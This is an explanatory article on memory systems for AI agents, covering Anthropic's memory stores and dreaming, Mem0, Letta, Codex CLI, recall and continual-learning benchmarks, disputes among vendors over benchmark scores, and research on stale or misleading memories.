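Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for running agents on a developer's behalf. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* announced the service's memory feature in April 2026, and it was still in beta in November. The agent sees the memory store as a folder of text documents. Anthropic reports that agents use memory most effectively when it works with the tools they already have, and Letta argues the same.

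A developer can attach up to eight stores to a session, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. For example, all of a company's agents could share a read-only store of company standards, while each user has a separate store that the agent can change. The file system rejects writes to a read-only store, so the protection doesn't depend on Claude following an instruction. Each store holds up to 10,000 memories, and the service keeps earlier versions of any memory that changes.

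Memory stores get messy because in each session an agent adds what seems useful at the time without seeing the whole store. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a feature called dreaming to address this. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes how the feature works, and as of November it was still a research preview.

A dream reads one memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. The developer chooses the model and can add guidance, such as an instruction to focus on coding style and ignore one-off debugging notes. The software first copies the store, and the dream then reorganizes the copy. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it found in the transcripts. Some patterns, such as a mistake that five agents each made once, may be visible only to a process that reads all of the agents'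 transcripts. A dream usually takes between a few minutes and a few hours, and its cost rises roughly in proportion to the number and length of the transcripts.

Dreaming leaves the original store unchanged. In the notation used for ChatGPT, M′ = D(M, H), but M still exists after D produces M′. The developer can inspect M′, then delete it or attach it to future sessions, either in place of M or alongside it. If a dream fails halfway, the unfinished copy remains for inspection. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, dreaming can also update memory automatically. That may just mean the developer's software attaches each new store before anyone reads it, in which case keeping the original helps only if someone later notices a problem.

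Anthropic warns that a dream instruction to change one sentence into another will generally have no effect, because the dream rebuilds the memory store from its sources. Developers should make small corrections by editing the memory directly.

### Leaving the notes to another program

An external memory manager such as Mem0 extracts memories from the conversation, so the agent doesn't have to write them. *Mem0* (2025) presents the program as scalable long-term memory for agents in production.

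Developers can add a separate memory manager to an agent they already have, and the agent doesn't need to interrupt a difficult task to take notes or remember to take them. But the agent is often better able to judge why something matters. If it tried four fixes before a fifth worked, it can record which one it would try first next time, while a manager has to infer this from the transcript.

Letta argued in April 2026 that memory can't be a plugin, because managing context is a core task of the harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. Letta sells such a harness, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but it also has some evidence. In August 2025, it reported that an agent with only conversation histories in a file scored 74.0% on LoCoMo, a test of recall from long conversations, and beat specialized memory libraries.

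The two approaches have become harder to tell apart. A dream is also a separate process that extracts memories from transcripts, even if it runs on the same model as the agent. OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI goes further in separating memory from the agent. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), which examined its source code, found that the main model doesn't decide what to remember. In the version studied, a small model extracts memories from recent sessions, several at a time, and a larger one then consolidates them. The software ranks memories by how much the agent uses them and removes stale ones.

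Rombaut compared 13 open-source coding agents. Claude Code wasn't among them, because Anthropic hadn't published its source code. His breakdown of memory covers all but one of the 13, Moatless Tools:

| What carries over to later sessions | Agents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | SWE-agent, OpenHands, AutoCodeRover, mini-swe-agent, DARS-Agent |
| Saved outputs, so that an interrupted run can continue | Agentless |
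| Settings that the user wrote, and a cache of the code's structure | Aider |
| Rules that the model writes for itself | Cline, Gemini CLI |
| The full record of each session | OpenCode |
| Memories that a background process extracts | Codex CLI |
| Three databases, including a graph of the code | Prometheus |

Most of the agents without memory were built for benchmarks, where every task should start from scratch. OpenHands's lack of memory is more surprising, since many developers also use it for everyday work. It loads instructions that a user has written for the project, but Rombaut doesn't count these as memory because the agent never updates them. By that standard, Aider arguably shouldn't count as having memory either. Only Cline and Gemini CLI have the model doing the work write its own lasting notes, so MemGPT's central idea was uncommon among these agents.

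### One lesson in two agents

Suppose a project's usual build command is `make -j8`, which compiles up to eight files at once. On an old office laptop, the build runs out of memory and crashes, but the agent tries `make -j2` and it works. The agent should save the note "On the old laptop, build with `make -j2`". The note should name the laptop because the slower command would only waste time on every other machine.

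A Letta agent with memory blocks, as in late 2025, would insert this sentence in a block about the project. The sentence would then be in the context window from the start of the next session, and the agent would use the right command. If the agent puts it in archival storage instead, it has little reason to search there when later asked to "build the project", and the build crashes again. If it saves nothing, the failed attempt is still in the message history, where the agent could find it after the second crash. A background agent could also harm the entry by shortening it to "Build with `make -j2`".

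In the current version of Letta, the agent writes a lesson to a file, either at the top level, where it is always in the context window, or in a subfolder. After the agent commits the change and pushes it to Letta's servers, the lesson reaches every computer the agent runs on. A lesson that applies only to a user's laptop therefore also reaches their desktop, which does no harm as long as the lesson names the machine.

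Claude Code might not save the lesson. In April 2026, Anthropic still listed build commands and debugging insights among the uses of auto memory, but according to the September page, Claude skips debugging fixes and anything else it can derive from the code. The laptop's shortage of RAM isn't in the code, so the lesson could still qualify. The user can make sure it's saved by telling Claude to remember it. Claude then writes a short file and adds a line to the index, which it will see at the start of the next session on that laptop.

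The auto memory files stay on the laptop because they don't sync between machines. The desktop therefore keeps using `make -j8`, which is correct there, even if Claude's note doesn't mention the laptop. But if the lesson applied to every machine, such as a library the project needs, Claude would have to relearn it on each one. That kind of lesson belongs in the project's CLAUDE.md, which the team shares along with the code.

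Dreaming adds a risk if the same project runs in Managed Agents on machines of different sizes. The transcripts would show `make -j8` crashing in one session and succeeding in another. If the entry doesn't say which machine the crash happened on, the results look contradictory, and a process that keeps the latest value might keep whichever command worked most recently.

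## How accurately do these systems recall and update facts?

Most memory errors are noticed only when someone asks a question and already knows the right answer. Researchers therefore write long, invented conversations with facts hidden in them, give them to the system, and ask questions about them. Most of the scores that memory companies advertise come from two such tests, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, both from 2024.

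### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, a benchmark built from chats between two language models. Each model played a character with a timeline of life events, and human annotators corrected the conversations. In the published version, conversations average about 16,000 tokens and span up to 32 sessions. Developers now usually test on ten conversations with 1,540 questions. *AMA* (2026) counts 841 questions that ask for a single fact, while the others involve combining facts, working out dates or adding general knowledge.

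In a typical item, one speaker asks what they got on their last trip to Hawaii, and the correct answer is a shell necklace. *Memori* (Borro, Macarini and colleagues, 2026) reprints this example as part of the instructions for the language model that grades the answers.

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is closer to how people use a chatbot. It has 500 questions about conversations between a user and an assistant. The questions test whether a system can find a detail, combine information from several sessions, reason about dates, detect that a fact has changed, and report that the user never mentioned something. The simulated user reveals the relevant facts indirectly, for example by mentioning a new car while asking for help with car insurance. The researchers then hide that session among unrelated ones. The standard history has about 115,000 tokens, and a longer version has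 1.5 million.

In August 2024, people typed much shorter histories, of three to six sessions, into ChatGPT and asked it 97 of the questions. ChatGPT answered 58% correctly with GPT-4o and 71% with the smaller GPT-4o mini, while GPT-4o answered 92% correctly when it could read the whole history. ChatGPT's memory was then its original list of saved memories, which OpenAI has since replaced.

### The best scores, and why vendors dispute them

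By 2026 the scores were much higher. On LongMemEval, memnode's *Agent Memory Benchmarks 2026* (2026) lists OMEGA at 95.4% and a Mastra system at 94.87%, and Mem0 reports 94.4% for its own product. On LoCoMo, Mem0's leaderboard lists ZeroMemory at 96.1%, Zep at 94.7% and Mem0 at 92.5%.

Two of those LoCoMo scores are higher than a perfect system should get. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) found errors in the benchmark's answers to 99 of its 1,540 questions, so a system that is always right would score about 93.6%. One of these answers is "Ferrari 488 GTB", although the conversation contains only "this beauty" and a photo caption about a red sports car. The car's model appears only in a search term for the stock photo, and no memory system sees that search term.

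The grading is a bigger problem. Penfield Labs wrote a deliberately wrong but on-topic answer to every question, and the grading model accepted 63% of them. It rejected most answers with wrong names or dates but often accepted vague ones. This is unsurprising because its instructions, which Borro and colleagues reprint, are to accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic".

The dispute among vendors began in 2025, when Mem0 published a comparison that put its own product ahead of a competitor, Zep, which it scored at 66%. Zep replied in *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* that Mem0 had set up Zep's software incorrectly, for example by treating both speakers as the same user. Zep's own run gave 75%, after the company corrected an error in its calculation. Zep later published a score of 80%, and its *Agent memory built for production* now lists 94.7% for Zep and 91.6% for Mem0.

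These figures cover different versions of the products, which have improved over time, and the companies also use different models, prompts and ways of loading the conversations. Even the baseline, in which a model reads the whole conversation without a memory product, scored about 73% in Mem0's comparison and 87.5% in the one by Borro and colleagues. Zep's current lead over Mem0 is about 48 questions, which is fewer than the number of questions with a wrong answer in the key.

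In both of those comparisons, reading the whole conversation beat every memory product. A LoCoMo conversation easily fits in a modern context window, so the test can show that a memory system saves money but not that one is necessary. The product that Borro and colleagues sell scored 82% with about 1,300 tokens per question, compared with 26,000 for the full text. Zep also points out that LoCoMo has no questions about facts that change, which leaves out much of what a memory system has to do.

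LongMemEval does test changed facts, and its grading model agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. But its standard histories also fit in current context windows, so a high score may partly reflect how well the model reads. The largest histories in BEAM, the benchmark mentioned earlier, don't fit. Mem0 reports 93.4% on LongMemEval but 64.1% on BEAM with a million tokens of history and 48.6% with ten million. BEAM also asks different questions, so length may not explain the whole drop. Still, the BEAM scores are probably a better guide to how an assistant performs after years of use.

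### OpenAI's three evaluations

OpenAI tests ChatGPT with its own evaluations. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the scores for the 2025 and 2026 versions of ChatGPT's memory.

| Evaluation | What ChatGPT has to do | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | Use a fact from earlier chats, such as which camera the user owns, when the user asks what to buy for "my photography setup" | 67.9% | 82.8% |
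| Following preferences | Act on a wish or constraint, such as suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy over time | Give the right answer when the passage of time has changed it, for example after a trip has ended | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The error rate on time-sensitive prompts fell by almost half. This fits the design, because dreaming can rewrite a memory after the date in it has passed. About a quarter of these prompts still get a wrong answer.

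These figures are hard to evaluate because OpenAI doesn't disclose how many prompts it used, whether the histories come from real users, how long they are, who or what grades the answers, or which language model produced each score. If the 2026 system ran on a better model, some of the gain may have come from that model rather than from changes to memory. OpenAI also writes that the model is "rewarded" for using the right context, a term from training, but doesn't explain whether it trained the system on similar prompts. The scores describe memory on the Plus and Pro plans, so they may not hold for free users.

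### Knowing a preference and acting on it

An assistant can remember that its user has a pollen allergy and still recommend a picnic in a meadow. A recall test would miss this failure. If researchers test only the recommendation, a good answer could be luck, and a bad one could mean either that the assistant forgot the allergy or that it failed to consider it. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, therefore tested both recall and recommendations for the same preference.

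One test used 50 invented users with 20 preferences each, and each preference appears in three versions of a conversation. In the explicit version, for example, a user says that pollen gives them hay fever every spring. In the incidental version, the user asks for help with an email that mentions sneezing and a plan to meet at a tea house instead of the park. In the inferential version, the user describes watery eyes on windy days among the blossoms and asks for tablets that won't make them sleepy, but never mentions an allergy.

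After the system has processed all the conversations, it gets two tests in separate sessions. The Know test asks directly, "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The Act test asks for something the allergy should affect, such as a place and a packing list for a spring picnic, without mentioning it. A grading model compares the reply with one from the same language model without any memory. The system passes if its own reply takes the preference into account better. The researchers then calculate a utilization rate:

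utilization rate = preferences that pass both tests / preferences that pass the Know test

Of the 16 systems, Claude 4.6 Sonnet did best, with the whole history in its context window. It could state 99% of the explicit preferences, but across the three versions it acted on only about two-thirds of those it could state. GPT-4o mini, also with the whole history, acted on 16%. Adding Mem0 raised this to 55%, so a memory system can help a weak model use information already in its context window, presumably because a short note about an allergy is easier to apply than a long transcript that mentions it.

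Systems were worst at acting on health preferences and second worst at acting on preferences about therapy and emotions, even though they recalled the therapy preferences best. Forgetting a health preference is probably more serious than forgetting that a user likes jazz, because a user with a forgotten peanut allergy could end up in the hospital.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap. If the model without memory happens to put allergy tablets on the packing list, the model with memory has to do better to pass, so an adequate reply can fail. The test also doesn't measure whether an assistant brings up true memories where they don't belong. Still, the gap is large, and OpenAI's figures are loosely consistent with it, since ChatGPT's lowest score is also for following preferences.

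### At which step the errors arise

A memory system can fail to store a fact in the first place. In 2024 tests by Wu and colleagues, the commercial assistant Coze often failed to record things users mentioned only indirectly, and it answered just 33% of the questions correctly with GPT-4o. Feng and colleagues found a similar weakness in newer software. With Mem0, GPT-4o mini could state 98% of the explicit preferences but only 31% of the incidental ones. Some of that loss comes from how models read text rather than from storage, though, because Claude could state only 49% of the incidental preferences even with the full history in its context window.

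Summarizing can remove a fact that the system had saved. Wu and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chats went on. In their experiments with different designs, condensing conversations into individual facts lowered overall accuracy, although it helped with questions that combined several sessions. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary can lose the exact date or identifier that a later action needs and still score well on general recall.

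To separate the later steps, Feng and colleagues took the 722 cases in which the system with Mem0 passed the Know test but failed the Act test. They first gave the model the original passage of conversation along with the request. It now passed in 31% of cases, which means that retrieval had failed to find the passage. If it still failed, they stated the preference plainly, for example "This user has a pollen allergy". It then passed in another 53% of cases, so it had failed to recognize the preference in the passage. In the remaining 16%, it did not act even on the plain statement.

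For explicit preferences, retrieval caused almost half of the failures. This makes sense if the software searches by similarity, since a request for a picnic spot doesn't much resemble a sentence about hay fever. The question "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" does resemble it, so a system can easily pass the Know test. All of these cases involved GPT-4o mini, and a stronger model would probably misread fewer passages.

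Agents that use tools also sometimes ignore what they retrieve. In the hardest tasks of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the agent retrieved the latest correct value in 55 cases but acted on it in only 30. Better retrieval made almost no difference to how often the agent used the correct value. The sample is small, but it suggests that developers who see wrong answers should check what was in the context window before switching to a better search engine.

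### When the memory is out of date

A memory can go stale, meaning that it was true when the system saved it but no longer is. The system can then answer wrongly even if every step works.

Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, tested similarity search on 468 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. For example, the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for Bora-Hansgrohe and later for TotalEnergies. If a memory store contains both facts, a question about his current team matches them about equally well. Similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time.

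The obvious fix, sorting the best matches by date, put the current version first 93% of the time, up from 46%, but the language model also receives the results further down. The share of correct final answers rose from 61% to 68% with GLM-4.6 but fell from 56% to 33% with the smaller Qwen2.5 14B. The order of the statements seems to have caused the drop, because when Murshed reversed it so that the newest came last, Qwen did better with date sorting than without it. A model given no dates may treat the last statement it receives as the latest.

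Murshed also compared two memory stores that both returned the same correct statement first for every question. One store had removed old versions of the statement, while the other still returned them below the correct one. Qwen answered 98% of questions correctly with the first store and 33% with the second, and GLM answered 98% and 68%. When Murshed showed the models the year of each statement, the difference disappeared for Qwen and shrank to 1.5 points for GLM. Developers can therefore prevent many of these errors by storing a reliable date with each memory and showing it to the model.

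*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with less text. The researchers gave models four statements, including the current fact, and then replaced an irrelevant statement with the obsolete version of that fact. Accuracy fell from 100% to 45% for Qwen2.5, but only to 88% for the newer Qwen3-14B. Frontier models may well score higher still.

### How memory can be worse than none

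*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested agent memory when facts reverse. In each run, a simulated agent did 160 tasks and had to pick the right tool for each. After 80 tasks, the correct choice changed without warning for the next 40. In those 40 tasks, an agent with append-only memory, which adds entries and never removes any, succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 31% for an agent without memory.

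An agent without memory sometimes guesses correctly, but one that follows an outdated entry is always wrong. Suppose the agent with memory follows outdated entries in a share f of the tasks and otherwise does as well as it would without memory. Its success rate is then (1 − f) × 0.309, which is 0.21 if f is about 0.32. On this simple account, outdated entries needed to mislead the agent in only about a third of the tasks to lower its success rate from 0.309 to 0.21.

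Zhou and colleagues give a more general condition. Memory does net harm when

ξη > b

Here ξ is the probability that retrieval returns the outdated entry, η is the probability that the agent then follows it, and b is the benefit from entries that are still correct. Memory does the most harm when the agent would have done well without it. In a second test, users reversed their preferences, and recent feedback already showed the new ones. After the reversal, the agent succeeded 84% of the time without memory and 14% of the time with append-only memory.

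Keeping only the latest successful entry for each kind of task didn't help in the tool test. The agent kept choosing the old tool, so it rarely had a new success to record, and the old entry stayed. TEPA, the researchers' own system, also learns from failures. It counts each entry's successes (s) and failures (f), and estimates its reliability as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). It retires an entry that has at least five results and an estimate below 0.3. That rule alone would be slow, since an entry with 20 successes would need 49 failures. TEPA therefore also retires an entry when its recent success rate falls below 34%, which it can check after only three results. Retired entries go to an archive, where people can inspect them but ordinary retrieval can't find them.

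With this rule, the agent succeeded in 38 of the 40 tasks after the reversal (95%). Most of its mistakes came in the first few tasks, before it had enough failures to retire the old entry. In the preference test, retiring entries brought the agent back only to about the level it reached with no memory, though this was much better than 14%.

These experiments used simple programs in place of a language model, so they show how the harm can arise but not how often it does in ChatGPT or Claude. Zhou and colleagues also ran a question-answering test with a real model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Append-only memory scored 58%, while TEPA and simply overwriting the old fact both scored 89%, so overwriting may be enough when a user states a change directly. But on a version of the test with a much longer history, TEPA scored 0% and append-only memory scored 35%, so retiring entries can also remove information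 a system needs.

To retire the right entry, the software has to detect when two statements are about the same fact. TEPA received this information as input, and its score fell from 95% to 78% when the researchers corrupted a fifth of it. Murshed found that matching exact names ranked the current fact first 97% of the time when every statement used the full name, but 17% of the time when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard.

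In Murshed's tests on 150 facts, Graphiti, the open-source software behind Zep, correctly marked most outdated facts as invalid, but its default search didn't use the marks. The current fact came first 35% of the time with the default search and 83% once the search used the marks. A recent version of Mem0 no longer had the step for deciding whether a new memory replaces an old one. Murshed also rebuilt ERASE, a published method in which a language model edits or deletes old entries whenever a new one arrives. With GLM-4.6 as the model, the current fact came first 95% of the time. With the smaller Qwen model, ERASE also deleted facts about people the new statement hadn't mentioned, and for 13% of the facts the search no longer returned any version.

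## Do agents with memory get better at a job?

People want memory to help an agent get better at its job, as well as answer questions about old conversations. A company that gives an agent a memory store usually hopes the agent will handle its hundredth invoice faster, or with fewer mistakes, than its first. Recall tests like LoCoMo can't show whether this happens, so researchers give an agent a series of related tasks in which what it learns early can help it later.

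### Learning gain

To measure how much an agent learns over such a series, researchers run it on the same tasks twice, once normally and once with its memory wiped before each task. The difference between the two scores is the learning gain. A single run isn't enough to measure learning, because a strong model may do every task well from the start, and scores may rise because the later tasks are easier.

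Suppose an agent answers four questions about an unfamiliar database and may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. Its score for a correct answer is the share of the queries it didn't need, so an answer after six queries scores 1 − 6/15 = 0.6. With invented numbers, the two runs might look like this:

| Question | With memory | Memory wiped | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 (9 queries) | 0.4 (9 queries) | 0 |
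| 2 | 0.6 (6 queries) | 0.4 (9 queries) | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 (3 queries) | 0.6 (6 queries) | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 (6 queries) | 0.2 (12 queries) | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The fourth question was harder than the third, so the score with memory falls from 0.8 to 0.6 even though memory helped more on the fourth than on any other question. A stronger agent that scored 0.9 on every question, with or without memory, would easily outscore this one but have a learning gain of zero.

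An agent that already does well has less room to improve, so researchers often divide the gain by the room that was left:

normalized gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Here that is 0.2 / (1 − 0.4), or about 33%. Gains can also be negative. Append-only memory had a gain of −0.10 in the tool test by Zhou and colleagues.

### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured learning gain on 301 tasks across six kinds of work. Each kind is a series of tasks with a hidden structure that a model can't know from its training and has to work out as it goes along. Two or three specialists reviewed each series for realism and judged whether experience ought to help.

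| Series | Tasks | What the agent does | Hidden structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Reports which parts of a radio band are occupied, from one scan at a time | 13 channels, some of which go silent for long periods |
| Bug fixing | 19 | Repairs two open-source Python projects | Where the main code is, which test commands work, how the maintainers write fixes |
| Survival studies | 20 | Estimates survival for 36 groups of patients with an invented disease | Factors that predict survival in all five studies, under different names |
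| Database questions | 40 | Answers questions about product reviews with as few queries as possible | Cryptic column names, and prices in cents for electronics but in dollars elsewhere |
| Poker | 120 | Plays against three kinds of rule-based opponents | Each opponent's fixed weakness, such as calling every bet |
| Sales forecasts | 12 | Predicts furniture sales in three cities from one store's latest year | Growth rates and price effects that stay constant |

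Conditions change partway through. After the twentieth database question, a simulated migration puts updated electronics prices in a new column but leaves the old one in place, so an agent that relies on its notes will use the wrong column. In poker, two of the opponents return after a break.

The simplest system in the test keeps the whole history in the context window. This is in-context learning, in which the model improves by using text in the window while its weights stay the same. Among the dedicated memory systems, the notepad has the model keep its own notes, Mem0 retrieves the ten most relevant memories, and ACE updates a playbook after each task. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex ran each series as one long conversation, compacting it when it grew too long, so their results provide little evidence about notes saved between sessions.

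In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*, listed these averages over the six series. A score of 0% equals GPT-5.4 without memory, and 100% is the maximum. Gain is normalized and measured against the same system without memory.

| System | Model | Gain | Score | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.1% | 19.6% | $30 |
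| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.1% | 18.5% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 14.8% | $18 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 18.3% | $50 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 13.2% | $32 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 10.4% | $14 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 15.5% | 9.2% | $8 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 5.7% | $27 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.1% | 0.3% | $13 |
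| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 7.7% | 6.6% | $63 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.6% | −7.6% | $15 |

So the agents did learn, but even the best captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats systems built to manage memory. This is true of the top scores, and ACE did badly given that it was the most expensive system tested. But the conclusion is a little too strong. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 had a lower score than the full history but a higher gain on the leaderboard. In the paper, whose figures differ slightly, the two gains are practically equal. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad beat the full history on both score and gain.

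Small differences in gain don't mean much, because the researchers ran each system without memory only once. In poker, the GPT-5.4 systems without memory won from about 65 to 142 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets in each hand) over the same 120 hands. Different prompts may explain some of this spread, but much of it is probably luck. The published margins of error don't seem to include this luck, since within each series they are the same for the gain as for the score.

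Keeping the full history also works only while it fits in the context window. The longest series has 120 tasks, and Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments can last much longer.

### When memory made the agent worse

The agents learned most clearly in the sales forecasts and radio monitoring. By the third forecast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history was ahead of the same model without memory. In the survival studies, no system learned much.

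The notepad gave its worst results in poker. Over the 120 hands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds without memory, 340 with the full history, and only 115 with a notepad. The notepad agent evidently drew wrong lessons from some hands and kept applying them.

Asawa and colleagues blame false generalizations and outdated beliefs for losses of this kind. They also found that some agents gave too much weight to recent events. In the sales forecasts, one agent decided that it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, and it predicted about 228 a year for the next five years. When its overall score then slipped from 0.945 to 0.936, it disregarded years of sales history, decided that it had underestimated the bed frame, and predicted 321 for the following year, rising to 580 four years later.

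Other agents had useful experience but didn't apply it. Before its fifteenth survival study, one agent had already seen data on family history, education and cognitive tests. That study didn't measure these, and 28 of its 36 patient groups depended on missing variables like these. The agent decided that those groups belonged to "a different study schema", submitted the same three survival estimates for all 28, and scored almost nothing.

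Asawa and colleagues measured the gain on the first task after each change separately from the gain on the tasks that followed, to see how much earlier experience still helped after a change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad benefited most from older experience, although it was slower to adapt. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with the full history, had almost no gain immediately after a change. They improved mainly while conditions stayed the same, which would be a serious limitation in a job where customers and software keep changing.

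A good score in one series could also have little to do with memory. ACE had the highest score for bug fixing, 11.6 out of 19, but it scored 10.0 without memory. Mem0 scored slightly lower, at 11.1, but gained 3.0 from memory.

### Newer models

In late November, the leaderboard still had no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), published on 6 November, tested newer Claude models on the database questions. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without, and Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.833 with memory and 0.644 without.

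The best result Asawa and colleagues reported on these questions was 0.55, by Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, which scored about 0.21 without memory. If Anthropic scored the answers in the same way, Opus 5.5 does better without memory than any of the older systems did with it. The gain from memory has shrunk from about 0.35 to 0.18, because the newer models score higher without it. But as a share of the largest possible gain, it has grown from 44% to 53%. That suggests newer models also make somewhat better use of experience, at least on this series.

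### Pokémon, and a map with a mistake in it

Anthropic's best-known comparison from this research used the video game *Pokémon Red*, in which players earn badges by defeating gym leaders. Claude could save notes in a folder and reread them later. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the results after about 10,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had won one badge and written 413 files containing nearly a million characters, while Claude Fable 5 had won four badges with ten files containing about 43,000 characters.

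Sonnet created separate files for battles, objects and characters, but they soon went out of date. At one point it spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move in the game. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 did better because it recorded only what the game wouldn't show it again, such as strategies it had tried. It didn't need to record its money or position because it could always read them off the screen.

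This is sensible advice about taking notes, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of memory from the effect of a stronger model. Fable 5 came out more than a year after Sonnet 3.7 and would probably have won more badges even with an empty folder. Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that there was also only one run per model. To measure what the notes contributed, Anthropic would have to run each model again with its folder wiped.

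A second Pokémon experiment is more informative because only the notes changed. Claude had to cross the Mt. Moon cave system from west to east. Its notes wrongly placed the Pokémon Center at the western entrance on the eastern side, so whenever Claude left the building, it treated the cave as already crossed. It fell from the same one-way ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached Cerulean City. Anthropic then ran dreaming on the same folder, which compared the notes with the exact log of the session and corrected the mistake. With the corrected note, Claude reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

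This shows that one false memory can derail an agent and that checking notes against the original log can fix the problem. It doesn't show that memory improved the agent's play, because the comparison was with a false note rather than with no notes. An agent with no notes might have crossed Mt. Moon just as quickly. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that outdated memory also hurt a coding agent's performance in puzzle games.

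### A wiki of 350,000 documents

Anthropic also tested whether agents could turn a large collection of documents into a useful reference work. It used about 350,000 internal documents, or roughly 420 million tokens, from Stainless, a software company it had bought in May 2026. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 wrote and revised a wiki about the documents over 128 sessions. Anthropic tested Claude with 25 questions. When Claude could consult only the wiki, its answers met 13% of the grading criteria after two sessions and 48% after all 128.

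Claude met 53% of the criteria with an ordinary search tool and no wiki, so the wiki's contribution is clearer when the two are combined. Together they reached 61% and saved about 20,000 tokens per question. The extra eight percentage points are useful, but with 25 questions they could come from a few better answers.

Building the wiki also takes a lot of tokens. Reading the whole collection once would use as many as the wiki saves over 21,000 questions, but the agents may have read much less. The token savings alone wouldn't justify a wiki that people rarely consult, though a company might still think better answers are worth the money.

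In another test, Claude answered questions about merger and acquisition documents. On questions that required it to connect several sources, it was right 87% of the time with its own wiki and 73% with direct search, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The same model likely answered in both cases, so a stronger model probably doesn't explain the difference. A wiki plausibly helps here because an agent has already worked out some of the connections. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, reports no clear benefit for a task that a single document could mostly answer.

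Search may be harder to beat in other settings too. *The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026) reports tests by the company Hatchery in which dreaming added nothing for strong models that could search their own raw logs. Hatchery and Anthropic each have their own approach to promote, and they tested different tasks.

### The right rule in the store

Anthropic found that its more advanced models did better when they were told only that they could keep notes for later tasks and were left to decide what to write. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) found that detailed instructions made a large difference.

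The test uses puzzles from ARC, a series of reasoning benchmarks. Each type of puzzle has a rule for turning one grid into another, and the agent has to infer the rule from examples. The test includes 25 types, and each comes up eight times, often after a long gap. The grid is new each time, so the agent can reuse a rule it remembers but not an old answer. The agent starts each puzzle with 16 points. It loses one point for each worked example it requests and one for each wrong answer, and it loses all 16 if it never solves the puzzle.

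Afterwards, the researchers froze the agent and gave it 100 new puzzles of the same types. They compared how much of its budget it used with and without memory. For example, if it used 20% without memory and 15% with it, memory reduced its use by a quarter.

With the model GLM-5.3 Flash, an agent program called prime-agent saved 25%, while a much simpler program that just stored the worked examples and showed them again for free saved 44%. Prime-agent's writer (W) had recorded a rule for every type of puzzle, but its retrieval (R) gave the model the rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it was needed. Retrieval failed so often because prime-agent showed the model only six entries from the store and chose them before the next puzzle was known.

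GPT-6 Luna, a newer model from OpenAI, had a different problem in each of three agent programs. In prime-agent, an entry carried over to later sessions only if the model marked it as global. The instructions explained this, but the model never marked any. In hermes-agent, the saved skills reached the model every time but contained only general advice. In openclaw, nothing was ever moved into long-term memory. None of the three programs produced measurable savings.

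Lenton and colleagues then told the agents to store anything that might help. GPT-6 Luna saved 42% in prime-agent but still showed no clear saving in the other two programs. Finally, they told the agents to write a short script for each type of puzzle, test it on the examples, store it and reuse it. With these instructions, GPT-6 Luna saved 62 to 72% in the three programs, and GLM-5.3 Flash saved 74% in prime-agent. So all three programs could support a great deal of learning, but the models didn't discover how by themselves.

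This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding. Anthropic tested advanced models, and Lenton and colleagues suspect that stronger models would need less guidance. Their instructions also described a good method for solving this kind of puzzle, which goes far beyond advice on note-taking. A company that knows its agent's job well could write similar instructions, but it would have to work out the method first.

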